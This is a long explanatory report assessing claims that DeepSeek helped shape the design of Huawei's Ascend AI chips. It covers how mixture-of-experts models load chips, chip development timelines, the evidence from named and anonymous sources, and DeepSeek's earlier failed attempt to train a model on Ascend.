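# Huawei engineers at DeepSeek: how an AI lab is shaping the design of Ascend chips

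## Who are DeepSeek and Huawei, and what can an AI lab influence in a chip?

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. The technology news site The Information reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, was helping to shape the design of future Ascend chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*). How much a lab can change depends on what its models require from the hardware and how early it asks for changes, because engineers settle most of a chip's design about a year or more before customers can buy it in volume.

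DeepSeek, led by chief executive Liang Wenfeng, develops large language models that anyone can download and run. It became known for getting strong results from modest hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips while larger rivals were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Liang has told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report that the company will train its next model, V5, on Ascend.

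Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers, launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and now aims to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. The 910C is in wide use, the 950 series entered commercial use in 2026, and Huawei plans the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028. Huawei designs the chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC manufactures the 910C's compute dies. Huawei also writes CANN, Ascend's software stack and the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. Much of Huawei's marketing focuses on whole systems called supernodes, which it sells as SuperPoDs. A supernode connects hundreds or thousands of chips through one fast network so that they work as a single machine.

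US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips DeepSeek can buy and which manufacturing technology Huawei can use. DeepSeek therefore needs a supplier inside China, and Huawei needs to get more performance from each chip through design and software.

### How a language model uses a chip

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the chips calculate how to adjust its billions of parameters to improve its predictions. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model answers users.

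Inference has two stages that strain a chip in different ways. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together by multiplying large matrices, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it can go. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. The attention calculation, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones, then multiplies matrices by single vectors. This takes little arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

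The chip mostly fetches the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. Without it, the chip would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Each token adds about 70 kilobytes to the cache in DeepSeek-V3 and 516 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues. At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3 and 52 in Llama. DeepSeek shrank the cache by redesigning the model's attention mechanism, without changing the hardware.

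DeepSeek's models are also mixtures of experts (MoE). In an MoE layer, a small router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so training it takes about a tenth of the computation per token that the dense Llama model needs. However, MoE models require more communication between chips, because operators spread the experts over many chips (expert parallelism) and tokens have to travel between them in every MoE layer.

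For example, a layer might have 256 experts spread across eight servers with eight chips each, so that each chip holds four experts. A token sits on a chip in server 1, and the router picks eight experts for it, two each in servers 1, 3, 4 and 7. The chip sends one copy of the token to each of servers 3, 4 and 7 over the slower network between servers. Inside each server, faster links pass the token on to the chips that hold the chosen experts. The experts do their calculations, the results travel back, and the first chip adds them together. Only then can the token enter the next layer, where the router picks again.

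If the eight experts had been on eight different servers, seven copies would have crossed the slow network. DeepSeek-V3 prevents this by limiting its router to four servers per token. DeepSeek added the limit because the links inside its H800 servers were about four times as fast as the links between them.

The links can put a ceiling on the speed of the whole model. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for an idealised system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers. It goes to nine experts (eight that the router picks and one that every token uses), at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes

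(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

The scheme allows for two such exchanges in each of V3's 61 layers, so a new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and a user gets at most 67 tokens a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the link speed in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Real systems are slower than both limits because of delays and unused bandwidth, which the calculation ignores, but the gap between the two shows why a lab that builds MoE models cares about networking.

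### The design choices a lab might influence

Number formats are one part of chip design that an AI lab can influence. A model that stores its parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 needs half the memory and moves half the data, but it loses precision. Microscaling formats such as MXFP8 recover some of that precision by giving each small block of values its own scaling factor. The chip's circuits have to support the format and add up the products of these values accurately. On the Nvidia generation that DeepSeek used, the matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when they add products of 8-bit values, which Zhao and colleagues found can affect the stability of training large models.

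A second choice is the balance between matrix units, which do the bulk multiplication, and vector units, which handle most of the rest, including conversions between formats. If there are too few vector units, the matrix units sit idle. Designers also choose how much memory to include and how fast it should be. Capacity determines how many parameters and how much KV cache fit on a chip, and speed determines how fast decode runs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, is expensive and in short supply, so it makes sense to put less or slower memory on a chip that will mostly do prefill.

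A scale-up network joins chips into one fast unit, and a slower scale-out network joins those units into a cluster. The number of chips in the fast unit matters as much as raw speed. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that Nvidia's 72-chip systems led their tests of DeepSeek V4, largely because all expert traffic could stay on the fast links. In eight-chip systems, this traffic spilled onto the slower network much sooner.

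Some part of the chip also has to pack, forward and sum the tokens in transit. In DeepSeek's training runs, up to 20 of the compute cores on each H800 did this communication work instead of computing the model. A dedicated communication engine would free those cores for the model.

Finally, there is programmability, or how easily engineers can write fast kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation. It depends on both software and hardware features, such as the smallest piece of memory the chip can read at once.

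All of these compete for silicon area, power and money. A lab that knows how its next model will work may help a chip designer most by identifying features the chip doesn't need.

### From specification to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into thirteen stages, though in practice the stages overlap and teams return to earlier ones. Planners first write a specification with targets for performance, power, area, cost and launch date. Architects then decide on the compute units, caches and internal bandwidth, and give each block an area on the die. Engineers describe the design in register-transfer level (RTL) code and verify that it behaves correctly. Verification can take up to 70% of a project's effort.

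The team then freezes the RTL code and accepts no more functional changes, only fixes that pass a formal review. Physical design turns the code into gates and wires. Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out. Fabrication, debugging and the ramp to volume production follow.

Published estimates tend to give one figure for all the work before tape-out, rather than separate times for specification, architecture and physical design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for chip design, puts this at 18 to 36 months, with teams of hundreds and a cost above $400 million. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months for designing a specialised chip from scratch. *Defying Moore* estimates about 18 months, but from a later starting point, the RTL, to the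 first working chips. Most of the numbers below for the steps after tape-out come from EMSNow, a trade publication, and ECIA, an association of electronics component suppliers.

| Stage | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, architecture, RTL and physical design, up to tape-out | 18–36 months | *Design Conductor 2.0* |
| Wafer fabrication | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced processes | EMSNow |
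| Final assembly and test | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
| Debugging and revised versions | Months for each revision | Wong and colleagues |
| Ramp-up of yield and volume | About 24 weeks | EMSNow |

The fabrication times are approximate. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, traces the same numbers to a 2021 account by the US industry association and warns against treating them as measurements of factories in 2026. Wang also cites a 2024 industry survey in which 75% of chip projects ran late and only 14% got a working design on the first attempt.

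Some teams now move much faster before tape-out. OpenAI (2026) says that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put it at about 16 months because they count from when OpenAI began hiring the team. AI tools explain part of the speed. Adapting Nvidia's library of basic circuit blocks to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers ten months, and a single processor now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Manufacturing time is harder to cut, although Negele concludes in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* that firms could probably get from tape-out to mass production faster if they spent more than currently makes commercial sense.

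The main reason for a chipmaker to involve an AI lab in chip design is the long lead time. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) explains that a chip takes 18 to 24 months to reach a data centre and must then remain useful for at least three years, so its designers have to guess what AI models will look like two to five years ahead. A lab knows more than most about how its own models will change. But it can be wrong, and a chip that fits one lab's plans too closely may suit other customers badly.

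Huawei plans to release the 960DT, the version of the 960 for decode and training, in the first quarter of 2027. The timings in the table put its tape-out in roughly the first half of 2026 and its RTL freeze earlier. If Huawei keeps to ordinary timetables, a request that arrived in autumn 2026 came too late to change that chip's silicon, though it could still influence the 970.

### What can change late

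Software can be changed for longer than any other part of the design. Engineers write firmware on emulators before the chip exists, and when the first samples arrive they update it to work around many hardware bugs. They can keep improving compilers and kernels for as long as the chip is in service. Shan and colleagues recorded a more than hundredfold rise in throughput on AMD's MI355X within a month of DeepSeek V4's release, with no change to the chip, but throughput had started at only one or two tokens a second per user. Nvidia's B200 started from a decent level, and its output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold over six weeks, which is probably a better guide to what tuning can do.

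Memory configuration can also change fairly late, because HBM comes in separate stacks. Huawei pairs the same Ascend 950 die with different kinds of memory to make the 950PR, for prefill and recommendation, and the faster 950DT. But the die's memory interface limits the choices, and the manufacturer has to reserve memory and packaging capacity early. System layout is even more flexible. Engineers can change the boards, the cooling and the number of chips in a supernode after tape-out, as far as the link ports on each chip allow.

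The RTL freeze settles, for practical purposes, the number formats that the matrix units support, the ratio of matrix to vector units, the on-chip memory, the communication engines and the link ports. Designers scatter spare cells across the die so that they can repair small logic errors by rewiring, but a new number format is far too large a change for that. It would require a major revision, with fresh verification and usually a full new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit. A set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars.

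Software can sometimes imitate a feature that a chip lacks, but this adds overhead. DeepSeek devised an 8-bit logarithmic number format that, in its tests, gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But on Nvidia's chips, converting numbers into and out of the format could make communication take 50 to 100% longer, so DeepSeek dropped the idea.

### Four degrees of customer influence

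The weakest form of influence is feedback. A customer tries samples or finished chips and tells the maker what went wrong or what it would like next, and the maker is free to ignore it. DeepSeek has done this publicly. Zhao and colleagues made suggestions for future hardware in response to many of the problems they described.

Joint software tuning goes further. Engineers from both sides rewrite kernels, compilers and sometimes the model itself to suit a chip whose silicon is already final. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the production software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The code is good evidence of close work on software, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek changed the chip's circuits.

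A customer can also get its requirements written into the specification of a future chip. Timing matters most, because the request has to arrive before the RTL freeze, and preferably while the architects are still dividing up the die. The customer also has to be important enough to justify the extra work. Chip designers such as Apple, AMD and Nvidia have this kind of influence over foundries. They help define new manufacturing processes three or more years before production, and sometimes pay for particular features. DeepSeek may be large enough to matter to Huawei in the same way. *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) cites people familiar with DeepSeek's plans who spoke of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for one data centre. The Information's two sources said DeepSeek was shaping future chips through a relationship closer than the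 usual conversations between companies, which best fits this degree of influence.

In shared design work, the customer's own engineers design part of the chip. The clearest recent case is Jalapeño, for which OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, as Axios reported in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI built the architecture around its own kernels and its plans for future models, while Broadcom turned the design into manufacturable silicon and supplied the networking. This requires a lab to have its own chip design team, whereas a lab that writes requirements into another company's specification mainly needs people who understand what slows its models down.

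## What did The Information report, and how well is it supported?

On 19 October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei to shape the design of future AI chips. According to the article, Huawei engineers had worked at DeepSeek's offices for an extended period, and Huawei had factored DeepSeek's requests and suggestions into its design decisions. The Information also reported that Huawei planned to give DeepSeek most of the early supply of the Ascend 960DT, and that both companies used TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels.

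DeepSeek has confirmed the joint software work. The claims about chip design come from anonymous sources, and no other outlet appears to have independently confirmed them. Most of the article is behind a paywall, and its public summary gives a source only for the general claim that DeepSeek is shaping the chips.

| Claim | Source given in the public summary | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
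| DeepSeek is helping to shape future chips | Two people familiar with the matter | Partial: an author with access to Huawei described requirements going both ways |
| Huawei engineers spent an extended period at DeepSeek | None | Reports of an earlier visit, in 2025 |
| DeepSeek's requests entered design decisions | None for specific requests | Nothing direct |
| Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most early 960DT chips | None | Nothing direct, but reports of large purchases of the 950DT |
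| Both companies use TileLang | None | DeepSeek's own announcement and code |

### The anonymous sources

"Familiar with the matter" could describe an engineer who sat in the design meetings or an investor who heard about them later. The two people may also have learned of the collaboration from the same place, in which case they count for little more than one source.

People close to either company could have reasons to play up the relationship. Huawei gains if buyers believe that a leading lab helped design its chips, and Liang has been telling investors that DeepSeek will train on more domestic hardware. The claim may still be true, but these possible motives are a reason to want details that outsiders can check.

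The Information has been right about these two companies before. Shortly before V4's release, it reported that the model could run on Huawei's latest chips. Huawei confirmed this within hours of the launch, in a livestream that Chow and Chen covered for the *South China Morning Post*. A product launch settles that kind of claim within weeks, but the public may never be able to check a claim about who suggested a chip feature, because chipmakers rarely explain where each feature came from.

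### What remains unknown

Public accounts of the article don't give the number of engineers, the dates of their stay or their jobs. The jobs matter because compiler and kernel engineers often visit customers to make existing chips run faster, whereas chip architects would visit to learn what the next chip needs. The two kinds of work can overlap, since an engineer who spends months tuning a kernel may discover that a missing hardware feature is limiting it and tell the design team. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei engineers went to DeepSeek in 2025 to help with a training run, which still didn't succeed. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek influenced chip design.

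Which chip DeepSeek could have influenced depends on when it made its requests. A request from early 2025 could have arrived in time for the 960DT, but one from summer 2026 was probably too late. The article's public tags include both the 950DT and the 960DT, though a tag shows only that the article mentions a chip.

It is also unclear what Huawei did with the requests. It could have turned them down, or agreed to changes it was going to make anyway. Many labs build MoE models and want faster links between chips, so faster links on a future Ascend wouldn't show that DeepSeek was responsible. A feature that suits DeepSeek's models and that few other customers need would be much better evidence.

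Nobody has disclosed who owns the results. DeepSeek might hold rights to the ideas it contributed, or Huawei might own everything. Huawei sells Ascend chips to many customers, so DeepSeek's competitors would normally get any feature Huawei builds into the common die. DeepSeek may accept that in return for something like lower prices or earlier deliveries, but no terms are public.

### The early supply of the 960DT

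The allocation claim needs separate treatment because a customer can be first in line for a chip without having influenced its design. Neither the number of chips nor the definition of "early" is public. Huawei will still be ramping up production in the months after the planned release in early 2027, so most of the early supply could be a fairly small share of a year's output.

DeepSeek's other plans make the claim plausible. The Inner Mongolia cluster that TechNode described would already make it a very large customer. Liang also told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, those chips can't be 960DTs and are presumably 950DTs. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) also names the 950 as the main hardware for training V5. If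 that is right, DeepSeek doesn't need the 960DT to begin training V5, and would probably use it to expand capacity or train later models.

Huawei would have a practical reason to favour DeepSeek. The first chips of a new generation need testing on demanding work, and DeepSeek has engineers who can write kernels for them and who often publish the code, which helps Huawei's other customers. But DeepSeek could also get the same allocation by placing a big enough order, or because the government pressed Huawei to support a prominent Chinese lab. Other companies will want the chips too. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs before V4 came out, five people with direct knowledge of the purchases told The Information. Huawei's plan may change before the release, and only deliveries in 2027 can confirm it.

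### What the companies have said

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the report. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since chipmakers seldom discuss unreleased designs.

They have been much more open about software. On 30 September, almost three weeks before The Information's article, DeepSeek announced on its WeChat account that it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend and was releasing them as open source. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) quotes from the announcement, in which DeepSeek said that Huawei had fully supported the work. DeepSeek also said that the TileLang language had made development more efficient and was simpler to program in than Nvidia's CUDA.

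The announcement confirms that DeepSeek uses TileLang on Ascend, with Huawei's help. It also says that, beyond kernels, the two companies jointly developed a supernode solution with 128 Ascend 950 chips and tuned its computation and communication. Through such work, DeepSeek may well influence how Huawei arranges chips in future systems. But the 950 was already in commercial use, so the project isn't evidence that DeepSeek changed the chip itself.

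### Independent evidence and repetition

Some of the coverage that followed relies entirely on the original article, so it does not independently confirm the claim. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026), published the next day in the trade publication DIGITIMES, uses the word "reportedly" twice in its opening sentence.

Other coverage has separate origins but supports different claims. TechNode noted that the November story that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend came from the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. The story adds to the evidence that DeepSeek is committed to Huawei's hardware, but DeepSeek could make that commitment without having any say in the design.

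Two days after The Information's article, Shan and Patel (2026) published *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, which analyzes the Ascend code that DeepSeek had released and reports their own tests of a 950PR. They describe the relationship as a trade in which Huawei supplies the hardware and its basic software, while DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineering needed to run them well. They say the September release is a product of this trade, which takes place through the language engineers use to write kernels. This technical evidence strongly supports close cooperation on software, but not influence on future chips.

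In *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 quotes its own source, a person close to DeepSeek, who said that working closely with Ascend and other domestic chips was one of the company's priorities for the year. An informed source also told the site that the cooperation with Ascend was already very close. Neither statement is specifically about chip design.

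The most relevant outside evidence predates The Information's report. DoNews' *DeepSeek横空出世前夜，梁文锋密会华为昇腾* (August 2026) carried an interview with Fang Xingdong, who wrote a new book about the history of Ascend. Fang said that both companies now contributed requirements throughout development and later revisions, rather than waiting for a finished product and adapting to it. The book also describes a meeting in December 2024 at which Liang asked Huawei's engineers to reach 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion calculations a second, with the A3 SuperPoD, an earlier-generation supernode.

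Fang's description is close to what The Information's sources said, and it can't have been based on their account because it came two months earlier. But Fang was answering a question about DeepSeek's growing support for Ascend, including its work on TileLang, so the "development" may have been mostly software. Fang also depended on Huawei for much of the book, interviewing its chief scientist for more than ten hours and settling the title with a senior executive. The interview is therefore better evidence of how people around Huawei like to describe the partnership than of whether that description is accurate.

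DeepSeek has also reportedly given hardware advice before. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions. According to Lee, Nvidia's chips had a bottleneck in moving data, and DeepSeek made suggestions about their design. Lee gave no date, but 凤凰网 places the visit around the release of V3 in 2024. The anecdote is secondhand, and Lee didn't say whether Nvidia acted on the advice. Still, if DeepSeek's engineers had useful ideas for Nvidia, they probably had some for Huawei, which has more to gain from them.

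### How "influence" became "co-design"

The Information's summary describes DeepSeek as working with Huawei to shape future chips. Hess similarly writes in the body of her article that DeepSeek is trying to "influence" the design, but the headline calls the arrangement "chip co-design". Readers could easily take the headline to mean that DeepSeek's staff are designing parts of the chip, a claim that does not appear in the public summary.

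The term "co-design" is confusing partly because people also use it for changes to the model. An earlier newsletter, China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as finding that part of V4's architecture was "in part co-designed for Huawei Ascend inference". In that case DeepSeek adapted its model to the chip, whereas The Information's sources described Huawei adapting its chips to DeepSeek. The newsletter also drops SemiAnalysis's qualification "in part" when it describes V4's attention mechanism, its experts and their communication as shaped around Huawei's chips from the design stage.

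DeepSeek also has its own chip project, separate from Ascend, which adds to the confusion. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek follows OpenAI in developing its own custom inference chips* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company had been exploring an in-house inference chip for about a year. The project was at an early stage. DeepSeek had talked to chip design, foundry and memory companies and was trying to hire experienced chip designers.

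### Which degree of influence the claims describe

AI labs and chipmakers routinely share some information. Developers typically give companies such as Nvidia and AMD early copies of major models so that their software runs efficiently on common hardware, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. DeepSeek gave early access to V4 to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, but not to the US chipmakers. This would have helped Huawei plan its chips even if DeepSeek had requested nothing, because Huawei's engineers could study the new model architecture before it became public.

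The work DeepSeek has confirmed goes further than this and counts as joint software tuning. If DeepSeek's requests also influenced chip design decisions, as claimed, it would be even more involved, as one of the customers that help write a future chip's specification. This claim is poorly documented, because outsiders don't know what DeepSeek requested or when Huawei received the requests.

There is no public evidence that the two companies share design work. DeepSeek was still looking for experienced chip designers for its in-house project in July 2026, which makes such sharing less likely because it probably didn't have a team to spare for Huawei's chips.

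## How did Huawei engineers come to work at DeepSeek?

Huawei engineers went to DeepSeek's office in 2025 to help it train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. The attempt failed and DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips instead, but the two companies kept working together on inference. By September 2026, Liang had told investors that he expected Huawei to deliver chips for training as well. It is unclear whether Huawei's engineers stayed at DeepSeek throughout that time, or when they began to collect requests for future chips.

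### The attempt to train R2

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it internationally famous, in January 2025. Chinese authorities then encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), the newspaper's report of 14 August, describes DeepSeek's attempt to develop R2 on Huawei's hardware.

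Two people told the newspaper that Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help. Even with the team there, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend chips. It turned to Nvidia chips for training and chose Ascend for inference, and in August it was still working with Huawei to make R2 run on Ascend. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The article doesn't say when the engineers arrived, but it was probably in the first half of the year, because R2's launch had slipped from May.

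Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* both took their accounts of the failure from the *Financial Times*. The story therefore depends on several anonymous sources who spoke to one newspaper.

Accounts differ on why R2 was late. One person told Olcott and Wu that the problems with Ascend were the main reason, and another said that labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected. In June, TechNode (2025), citing The Information, had reported that R2 was late because Liang was not yet satisfied with its performance and because US restrictions had made Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, hard to get. DeepSeek had used 50,000 Nvidia chips to train R1, including 30,000 H20s.

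Both explanations could be true. A shortage of H20s would have given DeepSeek another reason to try Ascend. It would also have made the failure a bigger setback, because DeepSeek then needed the scarce Nvidia chips. This connection is an inference that appears in neither report.

### What went wrong

Nobody has publicly identified the fault that stopped the run. Olcott and Wu mention only "persistent technical issues" with R2. They also cite industry insiders who said that Chinese AI chips in general were unstable, had slow connections between chips, and had worse software than Nvidia's.

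Any of these could ruin a training run. Thousands of chips train a model in step, so when one fails, the others usually have to stop too, and the operators go back to the last saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 2,000 chips would have about one failure a day. Slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for each other's results, especially in an MoE model. Poor software can slow down kernels or introduce small numerical errors that build up over weeks until the model stops improving.

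Inference tolerates errors and crashes better than training does. The parameters no longer change, so a small error doesn't make the model permanently worse, and if one group of chips crashes, the others can keep answering users. This helps explain why DeepSeek could plan to run R2 on the same chips that had failed to train it.

The size of the attempt is also unknown. DeepSeek may have abandoned a full run on thousands of chips, or it may never have got past a smaller trial. Failure in a small trial would reflect worse on Ascend than problems that appeared only at full scale.

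Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who follows Huawei's AI business, told the *Financial Times* that the company had "growing pains" with training but would probably overcome them in time. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chair, admits in TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* that the company's programming tools lag behind Nvidia's, though he says engineers' reluctance to give up tools they know is also part of the problem. Xu compares training on Ascend to dating, because a company has to try the chip to find out whether it suits them. He advises companies to start using the chips and solve problems as they come up, which is roughly what Huawei's team was at DeepSeek to do.

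### Inference on Ascend, training on Nvidia

A week after the *Financial Times* report, DeepSeek released a different model, V3.1. Goldman (2025) described it in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* as optimised for Chinese chips. DeepSeek wrote on WeChat that it had designed the model's number format for domestic chips that were about to come out, as The Decoder noted. DeepSeek didn't name the chipmaker, which could have been Huawei, Cambricon or another Chinese company that makes AI chips.

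The remark suggests that DeepSeek knew technical details of at least one chip before its release. It is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek influenced the chip. Because the release was so close, the designers must have settled the number formats long before, and DeepSeek was probably adapting its model to their decision.

DeepSeek apparently continued to train its models on Nvidia chips. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips, which the US bans from sale to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and smugglers then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. An unnamed senior US official later said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. If these accounts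 are right, the division of work that followed the R2 failure lasted at least until V4.

Huawei's role in inference grew in the meantime. Reuters reported that early access to V4 gave Huawei's engineers several weeks to optimise their software before the model came out in April 2026. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei said on launch day that its entire range of Ascend supernodes could run V4. Huawei also said that close collaboration before the release had significantly improved inference, but it made no such announcement about training.

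On the same day, DeepSeek told customers that it expected V4's throughput to remain limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship 950PR supernodes in large numbers. It tied the model's prices to the same supply. Trouble with Ascend had delayed one model in 2025, but now Huawei's production schedule affected how many people could use DeepSeek's main product and what they paid for it. This gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to want a say in future chips, and gave Huawei a customer whose needs it could study at large scale.

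### What Liang told investors

Liang spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026, and minutes of the meeting leaked in July. By then, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication. The investors included a national AI investment fund, so Liang had reason to sound committed to Chinese hardware.

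According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses the minutes, Liang was fairly restrained. He described a cordial relationship with Huawei and thought that working with domestic chips was inevitable. He was cautiously optimistic about training on Ascend but gave few specifics, though investors asked about training on domestic chips more than any other topic. He also said that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. He thought larger internet companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". His remarks suggest that DeepSeek did not yet rely on Ascend for training.

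The minutes may not be fully accurate. A copy hosted by the Chinese financial site Gelonghui carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. According to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. His reaction suggests that the meeting was real, though the minutes could still contain errors.

In September 2026, The Information reported a firmer statement, that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that Liang expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter. The Information's headline called this a big bet on Huawei, though the priority covers domestic chips in general.

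Liang may have made these remarks in May or at a later meeting, so the two accounts don't prove that he changed his mind. But there were other signs of a growing commitment. In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that the team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training on text. The leaked minutes put Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek at 16,000 Ascend 950s, and the cluster that TechNode described in September would need ten times as many.

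### One long stay or several visits

Only two original reports place Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's offices, and they were published fourteen months apart. Accounts of the work done between those reports don't mention where Huawei's staff were.

| Date | Event | Source | Huawei engineers at DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably first half of 2025 | Engineers help with R2, but no training run succeeds | Olcott and Wu | Yes |
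| August 2025 | The companies are still working to run R2 on Ascend | Olcott and Wu | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Huawei supports V4 on launch day after joint work | Chow and Chen | Not stated |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek releases programming tools developed with Huawei | AsiaOne | Not stated |
| Reported in October 2026 | Engineers have worked at DeepSeek for an extended period | The Information | Yes, but dates unknown |

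The record supports nearly continuous cooperation from 2025 onwards, but it doesn't show that the same team stayed at DeepSeek throughout. The two reports might describe the same stay, because The Information's "extended period" has no public start or end date and could include the R2 visit.

Separate visits seem more likely than a single posting of well over a year. Training R2, speeding up inference for V4 and developing programming tools call for different specialists. Engineers can also do much of the inference work remotely once they have a copy of the model. But DeepSeek may have wanted to keep its unreleased models on its own premises, which would be a reason for Huawei's staff to stay. Without dates or names, it is unclear which happened.

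### From fixing software to collecting design requests

The two reports also describe different purposes. In 2025, Huawei's engineers were trying to get a particular model to train on existing chips. According to the October 2026 report, Huawei had used DeepSeek's requests and suggestions in its design decisions. However, no public source says that the engineers' task changed from repairing software to collecting requirements for new hardware.

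Other evidence suggests that the software work and the hardware requests overlapped. If Fang's account of the December 2024 meeting is right, Liang asked Huawei's engineers for a specific level of supernode performance before DeepSeek attempted R2. The software work was still going on in September 2026, when DeepSeek released the tools it had developed with Huawei. Most likely, the design requests grew out of the software work and then continued alongside it.

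The failed R2 run could have produced many of those requests. When a run keeps stopping, engineers have to trace each fault to its cause, which is sometimes in the chips or the links between them. Huawei could fix CANN for the chips it had already sold, but faster links required new hardware. The *Financial Times* report doesn't say whether the team passed any such findings to Huawei's chip designers, though it would have been strange if they hadn't.

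If they did pass on the findings from R2, those could have arrived in time for smaller changes to the 960DT. Anything Huawei learned from running V4 in spring 2026 would more likely influence the 970.

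## What has DeepSeek publicly asked chipmakers to change?

DeepSeek has published hardware suggestions in three papers, which are the best available evidence of what it wants from a chip. Its technical report on V3, from December 2024, includes a short list. Zhao and colleagues, including Liang, wrote a much longer one in May 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the V4 models, adds four proposals that came out of work on a single kernel.

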